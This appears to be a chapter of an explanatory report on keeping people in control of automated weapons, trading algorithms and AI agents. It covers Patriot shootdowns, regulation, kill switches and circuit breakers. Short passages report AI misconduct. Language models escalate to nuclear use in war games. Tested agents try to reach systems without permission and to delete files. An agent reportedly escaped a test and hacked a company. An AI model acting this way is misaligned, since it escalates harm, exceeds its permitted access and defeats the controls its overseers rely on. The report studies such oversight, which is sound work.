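During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. Britain's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its system reported a missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's book, this battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and it fired when the crew made the launchers ready.

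The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Nearly everything in the sky was therefore friendly, and operating this way became dangerous with so few real targets.

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 is a warning against assuming that a person would have done better. On 3 July 1988, while the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, its crew shot down the airliner on the captain's order, killing all 290 people on board. The Patriot crew believed a machine that was wrong, but the Vincennes's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. Members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian fighter. The navy's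 investigation suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had contributed to the error.

None of these shootdowns started a flash war. The Patriots had hit their own side. The error that destroyed the Iranian airliner took minutes, but Iran's leaders had days and weeks to choose their response, and they did not retaliate with a wider attack on US forces. Scharre fears that future forces would remove the time people have to decide whether to escalate.

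### Evidence from war games

Since no flash war has happened, researchers have tried to simulate one. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, ran a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had large autonomous forces. Players could decide how much control to leave with people. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that machines might also miss the signals people use to show restraint. But this was a single game, and its designers had to invent the weapons and their behavior.

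*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) replaced the players with language models. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. Some runs began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often in ways hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

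Those models date from 2023, but the results from newer ones are not reassuring. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of the newer models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in most games, and none ever chose to give in or withdraw.

The experiments with language models are evidence about *r*, the strength of the response in the earlier arithmetic. They provide almost no evidence about speed, because the models took turns and nobody was trying to intervene. If a model escalates even when it has as much time as it needs, that is a reason not to give it command at any speed. The RAND game is more relevant to Scharre's claim about speed, but it provides much less evidence.

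### Why a state might keep its people

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, for example by estimating whether a blip on a radar is a missile. Judgment determines what matters, such as how many lost aircraft would be worse than one missile getting through. AI makes prediction cheaper, and when something becomes cheap, demand rises for whatever people use with it. Militaries will therefore need better data and more judgment. How far they can automate a task depends on both:

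| | Clear goals | Disputed or unclear goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Machines can decide | People and machines work together |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | People decide |

Defending a ship against missiles belongs at the top left of the table. The Patriot shootdowns belong at the bottom left, since the crews knew what to protect but could not reliably tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. Most decisions about whether to start, widen or end a war belong at the bottom right. Enemies also have reason to spoil the data by hiding, deceiving and jamming, so a task can move down the table once the fighting starts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars between forces that use AI to become long contests over information rather than quick victories for the faster side.

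Their argument explains what a sensible military would do, but it does not fully answer Work's question about an opponent that automates too early and may still win the opening exchange. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz accepts that faster reactions can win engagements, but he also sees a danger before war begins, because a government that expects to lose quickly has a reason to strike first. He stresses that militaries want weapons that do what commanders intend, so an autonomous weapon's speed makes it harder to trust as well as more attractive.

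Scharre shares much of this view. A government can tell a person to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust that person to work out what this means. He doubts a machine would understand the consequences in the same way. His best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw a warning of five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the warning system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre would therefore accept autonomous weapons for some battlefield tasks while keeping people in charge of escalation.

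States also have a more selfish reason for caution. A state whose weapons start a war by mistake has to fight it, whereas other investors may bear much of the loss when a trading algorithm fails. Governments therefore have a stronger incentive than trading firms to keep control, although that incentive weakens if they think waiting would mean defeat. It may also be weaker for a ruler who fears his own officers more than a software error, since a machine will not refuse an order or join a coup.

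### Rules and practice at the end of 2026

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though officers often speak as if it did. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires a review of autonomous weapons and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

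In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review into law. Each system would have to let operators supervise it, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. But the draft would also require the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

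President Trump pushed in the same direction that month when he told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date for it to begin operating is 1 October 2027. Owen West, who is in charge of setting it up, used to trade energy at Goldman Sachs.

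Governments have promised more about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of decisions to use them and of the actions critical to informing those decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision itself. The Senate draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The 2022 pledge comes closest to addressing the danger in Price and colleagues' story, where leaders make the final decision on a machine's advice.

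International talks on other autonomous weapons have produced no binding limits. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. An expert group agreed on a report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a treaty next. At the conference in November, Russia blocked formal negotiations and the United States suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) and Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). Stanciuc cites two diplomats who said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. On 21 November, delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding, by 2028. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the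 laws of war, said it regretted the outcome.

Accounts differ on how widely autonomous weapons are already in use. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as a reality that is spreading fast, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armed forces are deploying them in Ukraine. NPR reported in November that people still controlled the drones used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though remotely. The most likely account comes from activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), who said that drones that choose their own targets have been used in some instances but not on a wide scale. But human control has not made drone warfare safe for civilians. By the UN's count, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026.

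### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

When the price of E-mini futures collapsed in 2010, the exchange could halt trading because every order passed through one matching engine. A battlefield has no central operator who can halt the fighting. The laws of war are a common rulebook of a sort, but Scharre notes that they do not require a person to choose each target. Exchanges could also cancel trades afterwards, whereas an army cannot undo a missile strike that has killed people.

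The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty to add the missing pause. Negotiators would agree on a measure of escalation, based for example on the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If that measure rose too quickly, a circuit breaker in every side's AI systems would pause or scale back attacks but leave surveillance running. *Preventing a flash war* acknowledges that an aggressor might stay below the threshold and that a defender might lose ground during the pause.

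A harder problem is that each side would have to trust the circuit breakers in the other's weapons. When the New York Stock Exchange switched to slower auctions during the flash crash, other venues did not have to follow, but the SEC was able to impose common pauses afterwards. States have no equivalent of the SEC, and a country that paused its weapons alone would risk military losses.

In other respects, armies are easier to control than markets. A government decides which weapons its forces buy, how they test them and when they may use the automatic mode. A commander can order a whole fleet to hold fire, and a court martial can punish an officer who disobeys. No trading firm has such authority over its rivals, and the traders in the E-mini had no common superior who could order them to stay in the market.

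One side in a war can also break a spiral between two automated forces by not firing back, which reduces its *r* to zero. A trader cannot stop a market's fall by leaving it, and on 6 May 2010 the departure of many traders at once made the fall worse. Holding fire may mean losing ships and lives. A government that wants to keep that option must make sure that its commanders can still control their weapons once fighting starts.

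The argument from competition therefore has different weak points in trading and in war. In trading, a supervisor can change the rules for every firm at once. In war, being first is decisive mainly in narrow tasks such as missile defence, which leaves more room for human judgment elsewhere. But if states do start to race, no higher authority can impose a limit on them all, and any one of them can block a limit under the consensus rule in Geneva.

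## Setting limits in advance and letting machines enforce them

Few financial regulators have required trading firms to have a person approve each trade. Most allow machines to trade on their own, provided that people set the limits beforehand, can stop the system and are responsible for what it does.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, extended this position to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a chain of actions with little human input. She argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that existing rules were not written for such agents and that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic". She was making a point about practicality, without claiming that unapproved actions are safe, and she thought firms might need more sophisticated ways of governing agents and assigning responsibility for them. Trading firms were still using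 autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, so she was describing a problem she expected rather than one she had already seen in the markets.

### When an AI agent must ask

In June 2026, the international Financial Stability Board (FSB) published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a draft of 12 practices for firms that use AI. One of the 12 concerns human oversight. The draft describes several forms of oversight, with examples that show where the FSB expects each to be useful.

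| Form of oversight | What people do | Example or intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when needed | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts that an AI system raises | Firms with many AI systems to watch |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy to allow and set the boundaries | AI agents |
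| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce what it can do | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against a decision | Refused loans |

Having a person approve every decision suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, according to the draft. Few decisions in fast trading are of that kind. For agents, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms list forbidden actions and require approval at checkpoints, such as before a high-risk step or one outside the task a person had defined. Firms could also require one or two people to authorise payments above a certain value, or keep agents away from payment systems altogether so that a person has to carry out the transaction.

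In the final version, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and to oversee agents more intensively in higher-risk uses, as Reuters reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The draft had already mentioned checkpoints and value limits, so this is mainly a change of emphasis. The FSB also dropped its advice to adapt staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It instead warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is a change of approach, because a manager can rely on an employee's common sense to fill the gaps in a loosely worded instruction, but a firm that cannot rely on this in an agent has to write the limits down and enforce them by other means.

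Neither version is binding. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that firms can adapt the practices to their size and risks. It also describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

A trigger based on the value of each transaction does not limit total spending. If an agent needs approval only for payments above £10,000, it can spend £9 million without approval by making 1,000 payments of £9,000. A badly specified task could cause this even if the agent does not intend to avoid the limit. The firm therefore needs to limit the total as well as each payment. Regulators of share trading reached the same conclusion about orders more than a decade earlier.

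### What the American rule checks

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar venue. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Before an order reaches the market, the firm's system must compare it with several limits:

1. The order must not take the customer, or the firm itself, above a total credit or capital threshold.
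2. Its price and size must fall within set ranges, and it must not look like a duplicate.
3. It must satisfy any legal requirement that applies before an order is entered, and the customer must not be barred from trading that security.
4. It must come from a person or account that the firm has authorised.

Automated controls block any order that exceeds a preset financial limit. Surveillance staff receive an immediate report of each executed trade.

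Suppose an algorithm gets stuck and keeps sending orders to buy 5,000 shares at $40. Each order is worth $200,000, which is normal for the firm, so the limit on order size stops none of them. But the algorithm sends 50 orders a second, worth $10 million in total. If the firm counts every order against a capital threshold of $20 million, the system blocks the algorithm after two seconds. If the threshold is $2 billion, the algorithm can run for more than three minutes.

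Each firm chooses its own risk thresholds. SEC staff, in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), call this a matter of reasonable business judgment but expect a firm to be able to show why it chose a threshold and how the threshold limits its losses. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists unreasonable thresholds for trading desks among the problems its examiners have found. Some firms also relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked.

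The rule covers orders that people type as well as those that algorithms generate, so it requires a machine to approve a person's decision, the reverse of having a human in the loop. A floor broker can use manual checks for an order taken by telephone, written on paper and traded by hand. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks must be automatic, even if two people negotiated the deal face to face.

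The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own threshold during the day. This seems a sound principle for AI agents too. If the insurer's agents could reach systems they had no permission to use, a limit stored somewhere they could edit would not restrain them for long. Reuters describes a more serious case from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A limit can restrain such an agent only if it runs on separate equipment that the agent cannot alter.

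Pre-trade controls are good at catching orders that a firm did not mean to send or cannot afford, but they do much less to stop deliberate orders that harm others. The mutual fund in the flash crash could afford its sale, and its algorithm split it into thousands of ordinary orders. A check on price, size and capital would probably have passed all of them. The rule would not have applied anyway, because it excludes futures. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated futures trading in 2015 but abandoned them in 2020 in favour of broad principles for exchanges.

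A rule also doesn't guarantee that firms will build the checks well. Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012, when Rule 15c3-5 was already in force.

### What Europe adds

The EU's main standard for firms that trade by algorithm is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. RTS 6 requires similar checks on orders, but it also regulates what people do before and after the algorithm runs.

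European Commission rules require a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying it or changing it substantially. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment, so a human approves the algorithm as a whole but not each trade. Firms must also review and validate their systems every year and test whether those systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

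While the algorithm runs, its pre-trade controls reject orders whose price, value or volume is out of range, and limit how many messages the firm sends to a venue. Another control switches a strategy off after a set number of repetitions, and the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm therefore automates the urgent decision to stop a strategy and leaves the decision to restart it, which can wait, to a person. Similarly, if a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

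The European Commission also requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and staff in an independent risk function must do this. Automatic alerts have to reach them within five seconds of the event.

In the five seconds an alert may take to arrive, the algorithm in the earlier example could send $50 million of orders. In the flash crash, an alert that met the European deadline could have arrived just as trading resumed after the exchange's automatic pause. Such alerts help with problems that build up over minutes, but in the first few seconds the firm depends on limits that work automatically.

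If the problem continues, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue where it trades. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Compliance staff must have access to it or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does.

Pressing the kill switch has drawbacks that make people hesitate. It cancels orders that have not traded, but the firm keeps what it has already bought. A market maker that has bought 2,000 contracts and was about to sell them still owns all 2,000 after the switch removes its offers to sell. It must find another way to sell them or bear the loss if prices fall. Other investors also lose the firm's quotes, though losing one firm's quotes hardly matters on a normal day. A kill switch therefore protects the market from a single firm that has gone wrong, but it may harm the market when many firms use theirs together,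 as their automatic pauses did in the flash crash.

In *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets in Britain, examined how firms that trade with their own money apply these rules. It found that governance had improved since its previous review in 2018, but that firms' records of their own assessments had gaps and compliance staff did not always have the technical knowledge to challenge the people building the algorithms. These findings show whether firms had the required controls, but provide less evidence of how much damage the controls prevented.

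In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The bank's automatic limits blocked more than half of it but were too loose to stop the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled what remained. In January 2024 the EU's markets authority, ESMA, began a joint exercise with national regulators to check how firms set and use their pre-trade controls.

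### Who answers for the machine

Limits set in advance keep people in control only if someone has a reason to set them carefully. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them. An executive who signs a false certificate takes a risk, but the duty covers the quality of the controls and does not create liability for every bad trade.

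Britain goes further with its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Firms must also certify each year that staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

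This affects the argument from competition, because a manager who could lose their career over skipped tests has a reason to insist on them, even if rivals are moving faster and others would bear most of the loss. But the threat has to be believable, and regulators have seldom carried it out over technology. In one case, in 2023, the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over how he had overseen a supplier before a failed computer migration, which did not involve trading algorithms.

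AI agents make it harder to say what counts as a reasonable step. A manager can check that an ordinary algorithm follows its written rules. If an agent finds a harmful strategy that nobody foresaw, the manager may have a good defence, and then nobody is held accountable for the harm. Or regulators may decide that deploying such an unpredictable agent was itself unreasonable, which would give managers a strong reason not to use agents for trading. The FSB's draft says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, but it leaves national authorities to decide what this means in each case.

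The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and systems that price life and health insurance, but not algorithmic trading. A European bank that uses AI for both lending and trading therefore has to design human oversight into its lending system under the AI Act, while its trading system falls under RTS 6, which requires limits, monitoring and a kill switch.

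### Price bands and market-wide halts

Unlike the limits described so far, which each apply to one firm, circuit breakers apply to everyone in a market, so they can deal with a fall that no single firm caused.

Limit Up-Limit Down, the US mechanism for individual stocks, replaced the original five-minute pauses that the SEC approved after the flash crash. It sets a band of permitted prices that moves with the market. For large companies' shares above $3, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band is wider for smaller companies and low-priced shares, and for large companies it doubles near the end of the day.

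If a large company's shares have a reference price of $40, they may trade only between $38 and $42. Suppose heavy selling uses up the buy orders until the lowest offer to sell is $38. Buyers then have 15 seconds to take all the shares offered at that price. If they do, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange where the share is listed pauses trading on every venue for five minutes and then reopens the share with an auction.

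The band would move if the share fell more slowly. Once the five-minute average had dropped to $39, the new range would be $37.05 to $40.95. The reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%, so an average of $39.70 would leave the old band in place. The mechanism limits how fast the price can move but leaves investors to decide what the company is worth, so a share can lose 20% in an afternoon without a pause if the decline is gradual.

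A price band would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture during the flash crash, because each venue would have rejected any order to trade below the band.

The market-wide circuit breaker has fixed thresholds, based on how the S&P 500 compares with its close on the previous day. If the index closed at 6,000, the levels would be:

| Fall from previous close | Index level | What happens |
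|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

From 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% or 13% no longer halts trading, because the market closes at 4:00. US exchanges introduced the first version of these halts after the crash of October 1987. They lowered the thresholds after the 2010 flash crash, because the old ones had been too high to trigger a halt.

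A fifteen-minute halt gives people time to think. Traders can check the news, add up their losses, call clients and change the settings of their algorithms. Unlike the CME's five-second pause in 2010, a halt this long lets people at both the firm and the supervisor make decisions again.

### Four tests

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in China, US markets opened with far more sellers than buyers. The S&P 500 fell about 5%, too little for a market-wide halt, but the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single one. Market makers keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Many of the underlying shares had paused or had not yet opened, so market makers could neither value the baskets nor trade them, and many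 withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 26% at its worst, about five times as much as the index.

Each pause followed its rule, but the pauses stopped related securities at different times, so traders could no longer use one price to judge another. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause. The New York Stock Exchange's slower auctions had the same weakness in 2010. A pause is most useful if it covers everything that traders need to buy and sell together.

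China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% would end trading for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, the first halt came after 12 minutes of trading, and the index fell to the 7% threshold about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days.

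Fear of the second halt may explain those two minutes. The second halt ended trading for the day and was set only two percentage points beyond the first, shorter one, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do it immediately. But investors also had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and the market kept falling later in January without a circuit breaker.

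The American thresholds were seriously tested in March 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The index fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. On the 16th this happened a second after the opening. Trading resumed on all four days, and the index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, but its members had helped to design and run the system, so they were not neutral. The gap between the first and second American thresholds is six percentage points, three times the Chinese gap, and reaching the second one stops trading for another 15 minutes rather than for the rest of the day, as in China.

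**Crypto, October 2025.** On 10 October President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed within hours. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets. A trader with $10 who borrows $90 can hold $100 of bitcoin, but a 10% fall wipes out the $10. Exchanges protect themselves by automatically closing such positions shortly before that point. The resulting sales push the price down and lead to more closures. According to the data company CoinGlass, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders over roughly a day.

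These exchanges operate around the clock, in many countries, under their own rules. No authority could stop them all, and an exchange that paused alone would have left its customers unable to trade while prices moved elsewhere. Nobody can say how much a halt across all of them would have saved. Traders would have had time to add money to their accounts, but those with none to add would have lost their positions anyway when trading resumed. The episode is therefore better evidence about how automatic selling triggers more selling than about the value of circuit breakers.

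### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Economists call the suspected effect in China the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing set out the fullest theory of it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, which does not depend on panic, investors disagree about how fast the economy will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares.

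As long as the market is open, the optimists can sell a little whenever the price falls and so avoid going bankrupt. They can't do this during a halt. Suppose an optimist has $100 of her own and $300 of borrowed money, and holds $400 of shares. If the market halts and reopens 30% lower, she loses $120, which is more than she has. To survive that, she must reduce her holding to about $333 before the halt, because 30% of $333 is $100. So she has to sell $67 of shares while she can, and so does everyone in her position. (The numbers are invented, and the model itself makes the optimists more cautious still.)

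Only the pessimists are left to buy, so the price at the moment of the halt is what they think the shares are worth. Investors anticipate this, which matters little when the threshold is far away, but when it is close, a small piece of bad news makes a halt much more likely, so the price reacts more strongly than it otherwise would. Volatility therefore rises as the price nears the threshold, which makes the market more likely to reach it.

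The four economists found support for these predictions in market data. In their model, a halt does harm when people trade to share risks, because it prevents them from doing so. But it can do good when people are betting on mistaken beliefs, because it discourages them from borrowing to make the bets.

The theory is hard to test because markets are already volatile by the time they have fallen 6%. If prices fall faster as they approach the 7% threshold, the cause may be the threshold or the news that started the fall. The American market has also come near its thresholds on only a handful of days, so there is little data to compare.

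Pauses in individual shares are far more frequent and so easier to study. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order book data in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) and found that traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. Pauses tended to interrupt a run of falling or rising prices and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher afterwards.

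The usual defence of halts is that they reduce buyers' uncertainty about price, which the magnet theory leaves out. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that buyers stay away from a crash partly because they cannot tell what price they will get. An investor may be happy to buy at 5,500 but unwilling to send an order that could trade at 5,300 or 5,700 by the time it arrives. A halt followed by an auction lets such investors see the likely price first, and some will then buy, as may have happened in the E-mini in 2010.

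The evidence supports wide thresholds and short halts more than it supports abandoning halts. The magnet effect should be strongest where the next threshold is near and the consequences of reaching it are severe, as in China. European exchanges must publish their policies for handling volatility, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets them keep the exact parameters secret. Traders cannot rush to sell ahead of a threshold if they do not know where it is, but they also cannot plan for it and may pull back earlier than they need to.

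### A halt for faulty AI models

Breeden wants central banks to explore whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for simulations such as Project Logos, an experiment with AI traders in an artificial market, and did not propose a rule. She worries that agents responding to the same trigger in the same way could make a market fall much worse. Individual firms' limits would not detect this, since each agent might stay well within its own.

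An ordinary circuit breaker would stop such a fall once prices had dropped far enough. A halt aimed at the models could come sooner and leave everyone else free to trade, but officials would first have to know which orders came from the faulty model. European venues record a code for the algorithm behind each order, but trading firms assign these codes themselves, and the codes do not show whether 30 firms have built their algorithms on the same AI company's model. The FSB's draft recommends giving each agent its own identifier, which would help only if the identifier also named the underlying model and was attached to each order.

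If the model produced a third of all buy orders, stopping it in the middle of a crash would remove those orders from the market. The FSB's draft describes a kill switch that reduces a system's autonomy step by step until people are operating it. This is attractive in a calm market, but people may not keep up in a fast one, as firms that went back to manual trading found in the flash crash. A supervisor might do better to let a suspect model keep trading under tighter size limits, or to let it reduce its holdings but not add to them.

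Similar proposals cover AI agents outside finance. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests confining agents that trade and work with one another to controlled markets with their own circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are easier to set in share markets, because everyone can see a share's price and a 7% fall means the same thing to all of them. A group of agents that book travel, write software and pay one another has no single number that shows when things are going wrong. Designers could count messages, payments or errors, but a burst of any of these may only mean that the agents are busy. Designers would also need to stop agents from continuing their business on a network that had not paused.

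## Slowing the market so that people can keep up

Pre-trade limits, kill switches and circuit breakers leave firms racing for speed. Some economists would change the market so that arriving first no longer earns anything. In the earlier example, ten fast firms competed for a prize of a dollar a minute and spent the whole dollar on speed. If the prize disappeared, no firm would have a reason to buy a faster cable, and a firm could add a safety check to its program without losing trades to rivals that left it out. Supervisors would have less need to force firms to test their code, because testing would cost firms less. A venue's rules apply to everyone who trades there, so no firm would have to hold back alone.

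Most of the delays that venues use or economists propose last microseconds or milliseconds, though, and even a prepared person needs a fifth of a second to press a button. Such delays can reduce the advantage of faster machines, but they are too short for anyone to decide whether a trade is wise.

### Filling orders together at one price

In a frequent batch auction, the venue collects orders for a short interval, keeps them hidden until it ends, and then fills as many as it can at a single price. Budish, Cramton and Shim, who proposed running such auctions all day, thought half a second would be more than long enough. Suppose these orders for a share arrive in one interval:

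| Price | Buy orders | Sell orders | Shares wanted at this price | Shares offered at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | 300 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| $10.01 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| $10.00 | 400 | 300 | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| $9.99 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 100 |

Someone willing to pay $10.02 will also buy at $10.01, so buyers want more shares as the price falls. Sellers offer more as it rises. More shares can trade at $10.01 than at any other price, so all 500 trade at that price, including those whose buyers had offered $10.02.

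Sellers are offering 800 shares at $10.01, 300 more than buyers want. Those who asked for less than $10.01 sell all 400 of their shares. The other 100 come from sellers who asked for exactly $10.01. They offered 400 shares in total, so each sells a quarter of its order. A $10.01 order left over from an earlier auction would be filled before theirs, but an order gains no priority by arriving a microsecond sooner within the same interval.

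Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at $10.01 when news makes the share worth $10.10. In a continuous market, where the venue handles orders one by one, the first sniper buys them and gains $9. In the auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, the snipers have to outbid one another for the shares, which pushes the price to about $10.10 and leaves them no profit.

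Speed still matters when news breaks just before the interval closes, but a firm that reacts a millisecond sooner than its rival benefits only if the news arrives in one particular millisecond out of 500. In the earlier example, that edge would be worth less than a quarter of a cent a minute, while being fast cost each firm 10 cents.

Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas tested this in laboratory markets where participants could pay for faster connections. Participants spent less on speed under batch auctions than under continuous trading, and trading cost less. The experiment supports the theory about incentives, but it cannot show how professional investors would respond.

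### Taiwan's change of system

The best evidence on batch auctions from a real market comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which filled orders in an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) presents the change as a gain in efficiency and transparency.

Two studies of the switch reached opposite conclusions. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 of Taiwan's largest companies with similar companies in South Korea. Its main test left out the first months of the pandemic, but the results were similar with those months included. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong as the comparison. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a commercial interest in how exchanges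 match orders.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trading | Up 5% | Down, saving investors NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year |
| Shares on offer | Down 3% at the best price | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Volatility | Up 5% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 6% | Up 15% |

The findings disagree less than they appear to. Fewer shares may have been available at the best price and more at the next-best prices. Citadel Securities' 15% is the percentage-point difference between a 95% rise in volume in Taiwan and an 80% rise in Hong Kong. Taiwan's volume therefore grew about 8% relative to Hong Kong's, which is close to the other estimate.

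The two studies disagree about trading costs. An auction has no standing gap between buying and selling prices, so both studies had to estimate one. Indriawan and colleagues used the best orders left unfilled after each auction. Citadel Securities used the size of price movements over two minutes, which also reflects everything else that moved prices that year. The first method comes closer to what an investor pays.

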